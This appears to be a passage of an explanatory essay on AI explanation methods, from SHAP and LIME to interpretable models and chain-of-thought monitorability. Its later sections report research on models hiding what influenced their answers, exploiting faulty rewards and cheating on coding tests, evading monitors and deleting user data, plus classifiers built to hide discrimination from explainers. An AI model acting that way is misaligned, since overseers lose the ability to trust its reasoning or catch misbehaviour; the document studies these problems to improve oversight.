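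Two features can be added in two orders. The missed payment raises the estimate by 0.20 if it comes first (0.30 to 0.50) and by 0.40 if it comes after the second job (0.20 to 0.60), so its average effect is 0.30. The second job lowers the estimate by 0.10 if it comes first (0.30 to 0.20) and raises it by 0.10 if it comes after the missed payment (0.50 to 0.60), so its average effect is 0.

The calculation is correct. As Shapley's method guarantees, the shares add up to 0.30, the gap between her estimate and the typical applicant's. But a letter based on these shares would tell her that the second job made no difference, even though without that job her estimate would have been 0.50 and the bank would have approved her.

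Shapley's method always gives a share of 0 to a feature that never changes the output, but a feature that does change the output can also get 0, as the second job shows.

Averaging removes this information. The gap of 0.30 consists of +0.20 for the missed payment on its own, −0.10 for the second job on its own, and +0.20 for the combination. Shapley's method splits the combination's effect equally, so the second job gets +0.10, which cancels its own −0.10 and leaves it with a share of zero. An additive model with a term for this pair would show all three numbers. A SHAP report could also list combinations separately, but 20 features already form 190 pairs. An exact calculation for 20 features needs the model's output for each of 1,048,576 sets of features, so software usually estimates the shares unless the type of model allows a shortcut.

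### Local surrogates, gradients and counterfactuals

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced another popular method, LIME, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. LIME creates many variants of the case, runs the complex model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. The simple model is a local surrogate, meaning it approximates the complex model only near this case. The user sees the simple model's coefficients.

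The result depends on how close the variants must be to the applicant. If we fit a linear surrogate to all four rows of the table with equal weight, it gives the missed payment a coefficient of 0.30 and the second job a coefficient of 0, like the Shapley values. If we use only the rows that differ from the applicant in at most one feature, the coefficients are 0.40 and 0.10. The second job therefore has an effect in one surrogate but not in the other, and the method doesn't determine which neighbourhood is right. We can at least detect that the first surrogate is inexact, because its predictions differ from the model's output by 0.05 in every row. A bank that uses surrogates should report this error along with the coefficients.

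For images and text, developers often explain outputs using gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. Madsen and colleagues point out that a gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, whereas people usually want to know what would happen if an input were absent or very different. If a model treats all incomes between £20,000 and £29,000 alike and approves people above £30,000, the income gradient for a refused applicant earning £25,000 is zero, even though income may be the reason for the refusal.

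A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. The software searches for the smallest change to the input that gets the desired result. For our applicant, either of two changes would be enough. Her estimate would be 0.20 without the missed payment, or 0.50 without the second job.

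Someone has to choose which of these to tell her. She can't undo a missed payment. She could give up the job, but her income might then fall, whereas the counterfactual assumes that all other inputs stay the same. It describes how the model behaves and doesn't predict what will happen if she resigns. Its great advantage is that anyone with access to the model can check it by running it once more.

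### Testing for faithfulness

Most attributions are harder to check because nobody has the true list of causes to compare them with, so researchers have tested the methods indirectly.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the highlights each time. If the highlights explain how the trained network recognised a bird, they should change completely, because a network with random weights has learned nothing about birds. The highlights from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly did. They followed the bird's outlines, much as an edge detector would, which made them look convincing.

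This test can show that a method is bad, but a bad method can also pass it. For example, a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass because its output would change whenever the weights did.

In a deletion test, researchers remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Deletion would show that the zero in the loan case is misleading, since removing the second job lowers the estimate from 0.60 to 0.50. Results are harder to interpret for images. A photograph with grey patches over the deleted parts is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the output may change because of the patches rather than the missing content.

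Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from all the images, trained a new network on what was left, and measured how far accuracy fell. Several common methods, including plain gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. But the new network may rely on different pixels from the old one, so the test partly measures how much duplicate information the images contain.

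Researchers can also test an explanation method by planting a cause and checking whether the method identifies it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, and LIME highlighted the snow. This was a favourable case, because the snow was visible and the experimenters knew to look for it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports that the methods tested did much worse when the user didn't already suspect the cause, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur.

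Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender, and hid this from the two explanation methods. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial variants of a case, so the researchers added a component that detected these variants and applied a rule based on a harmless feature. LIME's explanations then listed that feature as the main cause, and SHAP's often did too. An auditor who sees only a lender's explanations could miss deliberate discrimination.

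In recent work, Madsen and colleagues, who work at the model developer Guide Labs, set two conditions for an attribution to be testable. The first, agreement, requires the attribution to predict, within a stated tolerance ξ, how the output changes when someone changes the input. If Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ is the change that the attribution implies, agreement requires |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ. For the second job, the Shapley share implies a change of 0 and the observed change is −0.10, so the attribution fails at any tolerance below 0.10. The other condition, validity, requires that the model's training included inputs of the altered kind. Masking a word is therefore a fair way to remove it if the model was trained to fill in masked words, but replacing the word with zeros or random words is not, because the model wasn't trained on such inputs.

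By this standard, Madsen and colleagues conclude that the usual post-hoc methods don't guarantee either condition, and they cite work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) showing that the available evidence doesn't single out one correct attribution. They also point out that two models with the same accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input, a problem that no test of a single model can catch. If the bank retrains its model every month, the reasons in its letters could change while its decisions stay almost the same. Guide Labs builds models designed to avoid these faults, and its researchers include Julius Adebayo, the lead author of the 2018 tests, so the group has an interest in the criticism. The older experiments were done without that interest and had similar results. They show that some methods fail under some conditions, which is a good reason to test an attribution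 before using it, but not to reject every attribution.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that where a decision can seriously harm someone, developers should stop explaining opaque models and replace them with interpretable ones (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, 2019).

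Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, it would be equal to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it can't tell whether their own case is one of those. Rudin also argued that mistakes in the inputs are harder to notice when a model is complicated. A clerk who can see that income counted for 40 points is more likely to notice that someone typed it in wrongly.

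This reasoning is stronger against summaries than against counterfactuals. "Without the second job, the bank would have approved you" describes very little of the model, but it is exactly true, and rerunning the model without the second job proves it.

Rudin's most disputed claim is that a readable model need not predict less well than an opaque one when the data form a table of meaningful columns. Many developers assume that it must. Her best-known example is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, using only age, sex and the number of previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts used. She also gave a general reason to expect such results, which is that when many different models fit a dataset about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. This is plausible but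 not guaranteed, and finding the simple model can take more computation and expertise than training an opaque one.

Results on credit data support Rudin. In 2018 the scoring company FICO held a contest to explain opaque models of loan default. Her team entered a readable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones they had tried. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared modern additive models with common opaque ones on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

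The evidence on the other side comes mainly from images, sound and language, where individual raw inputs have no meaning on their own. Madsen and colleagues' language model, for example, sends most of its computation through concepts and the rest through a remainder that nobody has interpreted. Without the remainder, the concepts would have accounted for all of the computation, but the developers kept it because dropping it reduced the model's capability too much.

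So the answer depends largely on whether the inputs already mean something to people. A bank with a table of incomes, debts and payment histories should train both a readable model and an opaque one, and compare them before claiming that it needs the opaque one. If the opaque model is half a percentage point more accurate, it gets 500 more decisions right over 100,000 applications, and the bank has to weigh those against the errors that its staff would catch only in a model they can read.

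### Readable language models

Nobody can write a language model as a short list of rules, but several teams have tried to train language models whose internal parts people can follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small OpenAI models, trained on Python code, in which almost all the weights (the strengths of connections in the network) are zero. After each training step, the software keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models.

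The researchers then took 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should close with a single or a double quotation mark, to match the one that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do it with every other part frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. The one for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the quoted text.

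This explanation passes stricter tests than most attributions do. The circuit performs the task when everything else is frozen, and the model does badly when only the circuit is frozen. For another task, the researchers used the circuit to predict a new failure. The model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal. The full model failed on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

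Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they studied in detail, and they estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same capability. They consider it infeasible to build frontier models in this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, is more hopeful because larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to interpret than smaller ones. Gao and colleagues also found this, but sparse models still need far more computation than dense ones.

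Finding circuits for chosen tasks also doesn't show how much of the whole model people can understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured this one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speech". Then they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this restores nearly all of the lost performance, while switching the weight on only where the rule does not apply restores almost none. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

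On ten fresh samples of text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the sparse code model had a rule that reliably held up, as did 9.6% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% of the weights in two dense models. An explanation can look far better than it is if someone tests it only on the examples that suggested it. In the dense model with 0.4%, 12% of the weights had seemed to have a good rule on the text the language model had used to write the rules.

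Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, keep the weights dense and restrict the signals instead. At each layer, only a small number of features from a very large fixed dictionary can pass into the main processing step, so the computation there can use nothing else. Storing such a dictionary for every layer would take too much memory, so the model calculates each feature's direction from its index number when it needs it. The researchers estimate that the largest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as a dense model of similar capability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) restricts signals in a similar way and reports that moderately wider layers can make up for the predictive loss from extreme sparsity. Because the model's neurons have known meanings, researchers can also use it to check whether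 other explanation methods find the right answer, much as they would with a planted cause.

The largest of these readable models is Steerling-8B, the 8-billion-parameter concept-based model from Guide Labs. Its developers labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 named concepts, such as "state elections". The model also learns about three times as many unnamed concepts of its own. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and the uninterpreted remainder.

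Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of these contributions. But this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it isn't the share that a person could read. A language model rated how well the named concepts matched the words they promote, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is a respectable result, but the comparison can't separate the effect of readability from that of less training. The claim that the performance lost to readability stays small as models grow rests on the developers' own trend lines, which they admit probably overstate how quickly the concept models improve.

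An early test showed that an exact sum isn't enough. If a concept is a real part of the computation, adding more of it should move the text towards that concept. When this was tried after the main training run, it expressed the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt did, but made the writing noticeably worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the intervention. The developers attributed these problems to the absence of such interventions from training, which violated their own validity condition, and added a later training phase to correct this.

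### Reading ordinary language models

The language models that most people use are dense and opaque, so researchers also try to interpret them after training. Mack and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the word "feature" in this work: a direction in the model's internal activity that an analysis tool finds, a component that later computation depends on, or a property of the data, such as whether a word is a noun. A tool may find a direction that matches nouns perfectly even if the model's later computation never depends on it.

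Probes have this problem. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the model's internal activity. If a probe could predict an applicant's sex from the activity of the bank's model, this would show that the information was present, but not that it affected the decision. To test that, someone has to change the information inside the model and see whether the score changes.

Sparse autoencoders find features without researchers having to decide in advance what to look for. They learn to rebuild the model's activity at a given point in the network from a few active entries in a large dictionary, and many entries match recognisable ideas. Researchers have reported up to 34 million features in one version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. However, Madsen and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders with random components scored as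 well as fully trained ones on some standard tests, including tests that edit the model's behaviour. Good scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that the features are the ones the model uses.

Attribution graphs link such features into a chain from prompt to answer. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable approximation, calculate how strongly each active feature affects later ones, and remove the weak links. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then combined them with features for capitals to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used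 the intermediate step.

The researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph showed just part of the mechanism. Gao and colleagues add that the graphs don't fully explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, and that researchers need a new graph for each prompt. They instead train a sparse model alongside a dense one and translate signals between the two. In an early trial, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a string with the wrong mark. So far this has worked for very simple behaviour in small models.

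These methods can't yet give a bank that uses a large language model in its loan process a full explanation of a refusal. An engineer might use them to investigate a specific suspicion, such as whether the applicant's sex influenced the result, and then test it by intervention. The applicant would need a shorter explanation, and the model's written reasoning is an obvious candidate if it is faithful.

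### Writing a requirement that someone can test

Since no method gives every kind of explanation, a requirement has to start from what a particular person needs to know. The template from Köhl and colleagues already covers who needs an explanation and what it should be about. Obaidi and colleagues advise writers to also state the trigger, which determines when the explanation is due, and the expected outcome, which determines what standard it has to meet. They also advise putting only one demand in each requirement.

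The method depends largely on who needs the explanation and what they want explained. An applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision needs a counterfactual. A risk manager who wants to know how the model treats income in general needs a curve for the whole model. Leue and colleagues call this choice between one decision and the whole model the scope of an explanation. They treat its timing (before, during or after the event) as a separate requirement. In one of their examples, an ambulance driver asks a traffic system how to get through a junction that he can't yet see properly. Even a perfect explanation would be useless to him after he has crossed. A refused applicant needs an explanation after the decision, while she can still dispute it.

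Here is a bad requirement:

*The loan system shall use SHAP values to make its decisions transparent to users.*

It specifies a technique but not the need that the technique should meet. "Users" could mean applicants, clerks or auditors, and "transparent" is as hard to test as "explainable". The developers could satisfy the wording by printing a correct table of Shapley values, and our applicant would learn that her second job had an effect of 0.

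A better requirement for the same system would be:

*When the bank refuses a loan, the refusal letter shall state one change to at most two inputs, all within the applicant's control, that would have led to approval, or state that no such change exists. Each quarter, the bank shall draw 500 letters that state a change and rerun the model version that made each decision, with that change and all other inputs as they were. All 500 reruns must end in approval.*

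It identifies the recipient, the moment and the content, and a tester can decide whether the system passes. Requiring 500 successes out of 500 is realistic for a model that always gives the same output for the same input. Because the test uses a sample, it doesn't prove that every letter is right. If 0.6% of the letters were wrong, all 500 would pass with a probability of 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a pass is fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 0.6%. For the letters that report no possible change, the bank needs a separate check that searches for one. The bank would still need the trial among applicants to find out whether people understand the letter.

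Under this requirement, the bank would have to tell our applicant in its letter that it would have approved her without the second job. The bank may not want to send that letter, and its reluctance would be a good reason to examine how the model treats second jobs before refusing anyone else.

A requirement can be well written even when an explanation isn't what users need. Obaidi and colleagues left correctness out of their ten guidelines, although practitioners had ranked it highly, because nobody can judge it from the text of a requirement alone. Their drafting tool cut the average writing time from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds in a trial with six practitioners, while 18 developers saw no significant difference in quality. One of the tool's weakest results came from a complaint about a shopping-list app. It wrote a requirement for "error-free quantity information for juices"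 and added that future development should follow the iPhone version. The requirement didn't describe an explanation, and if the quantities were wrong, users needed the developers to correct them.

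## Can a language model's written reasoning serve as its explanation?

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a large language model that reads each application, writes a page of reasoning and then decides. For our applicant, the model writes that she recently missed a payment and that her income looks unstable, so the bank should refuse. The text is in plain English and reads much like the explanation she asked for. Developers call such text a chain of thought, and they train models to write it because it helps the models solve hard problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the company's first convincing results with such training to mid-2023 (*An Alien Mind*, 2026).

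The training mostly rewards correct answers. It doesn't check whether the text is a true account of how the model reached them.

### Why the text can be informative, and why it need not be

A language model writes one token at a time. It chooses each token by running its input through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. An ordinary model can carry a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing it down as a token and reading it again. If a calculation needs more steps in a row than one pass allows, the model has to carry some of the intermediate results through the text.

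For example, the shop's refund agent might have to calculate the refund for three items returned from an order of seven, bought with two discounts. If it can't do this in one pass, it will have to write down subtotals, which a reader can check.

Many decisions need far fewer steps. The bank's model may in effect reach a refusal before it writes anything and then write reasons that would justify one, and the text would not show that this had happened.

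In 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues). They saw readable reasoning as an unusual chance to catch a model that intends to misbehave, but called it imperfect and fragile. Further training might make the text less readable or less accurate, and new designs might let models reason without writing it out. They asked developers to consider these risks when deciding how to build and train a model.

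### Faithfulness and monitorability

Like any other explanation, a chain of thought may or may not be faithful to the model's computation. Monitorability is a different property, which concerns what someone can predict from the text. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition. The monitor is usually a second language model. The property might be whether a certain input influenced the answer, whether the model used a certain theorem, or whether it cheated on a coding task.

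A text can be monitorable without being very faithful. If a model writes "I'll just make the tests pass", it has left out most of its computation, but a monitor can predict that it will cheat. A faithful text can be useless to a monitor, for instance if it uses a shorthand the monitor can't follow. Our applicant needs a faithful text because she wants to know why the bank refused her. A monitorable text could be enough for risk managers who only want to catch a particular kind of bad decision.

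Researchers often score monitorability by multiplying the share of bad runs that the monitor flags by the share of good runs that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad runs and doesn't flag 80% of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores about 0.25.

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a cause, as they do with attribution methods. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. They then looked at the cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

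Other results were much better. As Bürger and colleagues recount, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors caught cheating on coding tasks very reliably by reading the chain of thought. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) suggested that the results differed because the models that hid the influence of hints could have answered without written reasoning, so their text may only have justified an answer they already had. On tasks that the model couldn't do without written reasoning, monitors made few or no mistakes.

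### Text that is necessary but leaves out a cause

Bürger and colleagues show that, contrary to what Emmons and colleagues' view implies, it isn't enough for a bank to check that its model needs the written reasoning. In one of their tests, a model diagnoses thyroid disease from a patient's record, and a monitor has to tell from the written reasoning which facts influenced the diagnosis.

To estimate how often a fact matters, they run the model many times with the fact in the record and many times without it. Let p₁ be the share of runs that reach the correct diagnosis with the fact, and p₀ the share without it. Then

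R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the minimum share of correct answers that the fact influenced. It is only a minimum because the fact may also have influenced answers that the model could have reached without it. If a is the share of correct answers whose text reports the influence, the monitorability score is a/R, capped at 1.

Suppose the model is right in 60% of runs when the record includes the patient's sex and in 45% when it doesn't. Then R = 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, so sex influenced at least a quarter of the correct answers. If this influence is mentioned in the written reasoning for only 2% of the correct answers, the score is 0.02/0.25 = 0.08.

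The researchers also made the model answer without writing any reasoning first. They counted the text as necessary only if the model then gave the correct diagnosis with a probability below 1%. In these cases the text can't be a justification for an answer the model already had. Even so, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and one of the clinical facts influenced at least 24%, and the model almost never mentioned these influences in the text.

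A model can need the text for one part of a task but not for another. For example, it may have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units but take the patient's age into account in a single pass. Bürger and colleagues therefore replace the division into necessary and unnecessary text with a scale of four levels. At the lowest level, the model could answer without writing. At the second, it needs the text for the answer but not for the monitored fact. At the third, it can't process that fact separately from the text, and at the highest, it has to spend many consecutive passes mainly on that fact. They found monitoring failures at the three lower levels and didn't test the highest. They expect monitoring to work there, and they think the tests by Emmons and colleagues were probably of this kind.

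The experiments used four open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families on harmless tasks, so the percentages may not hold for the largest commercial models. The method also measures influence over many runs, so it can't show a patient whether their sex affected their own diagnosis.

So the bank shouldn't copy the model's reasoning into its refusal letters. It can treat the reasons in the text as hypotheses and test them as it would test a counterfactual. If the stated reason is unstable income, the bank can run the application 100 times as it stands and 100 times with a steady income. If the refusal rate hardly changes, the stated reason is wrong or at least incomplete. The bank also has to test facts that the text doesn't mention, such as the second job, because it can't tell from the text what has been left out.

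### Five conditions for monitoring

For monitoring to work, the model must need the text, but other conditions must hold too. Davies and Bearman (2026) describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and propose that developers publish an indicator for each condition.

The model must write out its reasoning, and it must need that text to reason about complex problems. To let qualified outsiders check this, developers would give them the raw text and enough detail about the model's architecture to determine whether it can reason in some other way. The text alone could mislead them, since a model may keep writing at length while doing more of its reasoning internally. Developers have reasons to keep the text and the architectural details secret. Competitors could train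 their own models on the text, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to groups such as governments and accredited researchers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already read raw chains of thought in a pilot with several developers.

The text must also be in readable human language. A language model calibrated against human ratings scores legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and the average score is the indicator. Hard-to-read reasoning already occurs. When OpenAI published excerpts from the reasoning of misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language interpretations beside them.

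Readable text must then be faithful, and Davies and Bearman list three ways in which it can fail:

- The model may justify an answer it already had. Planted hints can reveal this.
- The model may need to write in order to compute, although the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can test for this by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes as it should.
- The wording may carry a hidden code. If a paraphrase with the same meaning makes the model do worse, the exact words were doing some of the work.

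No single test detects all three, so the indicator is a set of scores.

The fourth condition is that a monitor detects harmful behaviour when it reads the text, measured by the share of harmful acts it misses in standard tests. Finally, reading the text must help the monitor catch more harmful acts than it would by watching the model's actions alone. If a monitor catches 70% of harmful acts from actions alone and 90% when it also reads the reasoning, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Uplift could fall because the text has become less useful or because monitors have become better at judging actions.

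Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on these indicators. All three got a "full" mark for uplift and "partial" marks for the other four. A partial mark typically means that a developer tested only one kind of task, or published the result in a research paper instead of the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). The developers can't be compared even on uplift, because they measure it on different tasks and in different ways. The choice of indicators also involved judgement, since Davies and Bearman picked them from 21 candidates, which they scored from 1 to 5 without defining the scores in between.

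### How training changes the text

Baker and colleagues tried to improve a model's reasoning text by punishing the model when the text looked suspicious. This can backfire, because a model may learn to leave out the suspicious thoughts and misbehave anyway. Many researchers therefore advise developers not to grade the chain of thought at all.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) shows that this precaution isn't sufficient. Yan and Hewitt studied faulty rewards, which reinforce something other than what the model was instructed to do. Such faults are hard to avoid because developers can't check every answer perfectly. For each of three open models, they trained one copy with a correct reward and another with a faulty one, and gave both the same prompts. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the faulty reward gave credit only to answers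 that exceeded it. In another, the model had to compare two replies that people liked equally, and the faulty reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. In the third, the faulty reward gave credit to programs that passed some of the tests but not all of them.

The copies trained on the faulty reward exploited it in 87% of runs on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read the text flagged only 18% of the runs with exploitation. When it tried to tell from the text which reward a model had trained on, its average score was 0.17, worse than a coin flip. In the word-limit task, some models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. Nobody had rewarded or punished the text. The models kept writing about their instructions as they had before, while the training changed what they did.

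The word-limit reward contradicts the prompt more directly than most real mistakes would, and results on the programming task varied widely between training runs. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a direct contradiction. If the bank trained its model on the decisions of loan officers who quietly marked down applicants with second jobs, the model could learn to do the same while writing only about the official lending policy.

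Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know the fault in advance. They collected answers that had earned high and low rewards during training, had a language model guess which behaviour was being rewarded, and kept the guess that most helped an untrained model earn the reward. They then added that guess to the training prompts. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The text also became blunt, with one model writing, "We need to produce buggy solution". The remedy exposes the bad behaviour, but developers still have to correct the reward.

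Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train the text directly, but without a monitor whose approval the model could learn to win. Their method rewards text that helps to predict the output. For one prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning and output. The software then calculates how likely each output is after its own reasoning, and how likely it is on average after all the reasoning texts for that prompt. Leaving aside a correction for length, the reward is

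reward = log [ p(output | its own text) / average p(output | each text) ]

Suppose the bank's model writes four texts, and the probability of a refusal is 0.8 after the first and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others, for an average of 0.3. If the first text led to a refusal, its reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If a refusal were equally likely after all four, the reward would be 0, because the text would give no information about the decision. The method concentrates on the least informative texts. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given text, so that the model can't easily earn the reward by inventing a private code.

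The researchers tried this on a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. At first, a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training it caught 37.4%, and false alarms on honest solutions rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty it caught 54.5%, but it wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest solutions. They also used the method on a larger model that they had trained to reason briefly, which saves money but had made its reasoning less complete. The method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on one set of science questions while keeping 80% of the savings, but it recovered only 24% on competition mathematics.

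These results are encouraging, although the monitor still missed more than 60% of the small model's remaining cheating. The training also reduced how often the model cheated, from 86.3% of runs to 26.6%, so it changed the model's behaviour as well as its text. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra

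In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and monitors could learn less from its reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as less monitorable and better aligned, meaning that it keeps more closely to what its users and developers intend. The details are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

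| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 | 34 |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning text (AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |

The first row is OpenAI's evidence of better behaviour. Serious misbehaviour includes deleting a user's cloud data without asking. The other two rows show why the written reasoning is becoming less reliable. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning has less need to write it, and one that can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning has more control over what a reader sees. The institute warned that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high because the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

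OpenAI measured monitorability with the tests from Guan and colleagues, comparing monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most text lengths. Monitors that saw everything also did worse on Astra, but those that saw only the actions and outputs did better.

Most of the decline came from shorter texts, some of them empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. In two sets of tests, though, even the longer texts were less informative. One set used health questions to which the testers had added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons it wrote down appeared unrelated to the opinion. Bürger and colleagues had found the same kind of omission in much smaller models.

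When OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol in several tests. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

The two trends aren't independent. OpenAI counted the flags in the first row with its own monitor. If that monitor reads the reasoning as well as the actions, as OpenAI's production monitor does, it may have flagged Astra less often partly because the reasoning revealed less. This seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, since actions alone reveal many serious cases, and Astra's actions were easier to judge than Sol's. But nobody can tell from the flags how much of the improvement is real. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, adds to the uncertainty.

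OpenAI released the model because it considered the better behaviour more important, and it extended its monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools. It also wrote that it would not accept a further decline beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model behaves well outside its tests.

### What is known about recurrent depth

About two days before the release, the technology publication *The Information* reported that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...* (Kahn, 2026) repeated the report in *Fortune* and collected reactions. A looped transformer sends its data through the same block of layers several times before it writes the next token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B,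 a small model that runs its 22 layers twice. It computes like a 44-layer model but stores weights for only 22 layers.

A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but the loop allows more computation between written tokens, which matters for monitoring. A model's opaque serial depth is the longest calculation it can do without readable intermediate steps. The AI safety group Redwood Research has proposed a precise version of this measure, which developers could calculate from the architecture, training plan and intended use before they train the model. The group recommends using it alongside tests of monitorability.

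OpenAI's statements confirm less than the press reported. In a post quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Pachocki wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. The system card's discussion of monitorability doesn't mention looping by name. In it, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause Astra's greater control over its text, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the text in training. In a later report, Davies and Bearman still write that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the looped design.

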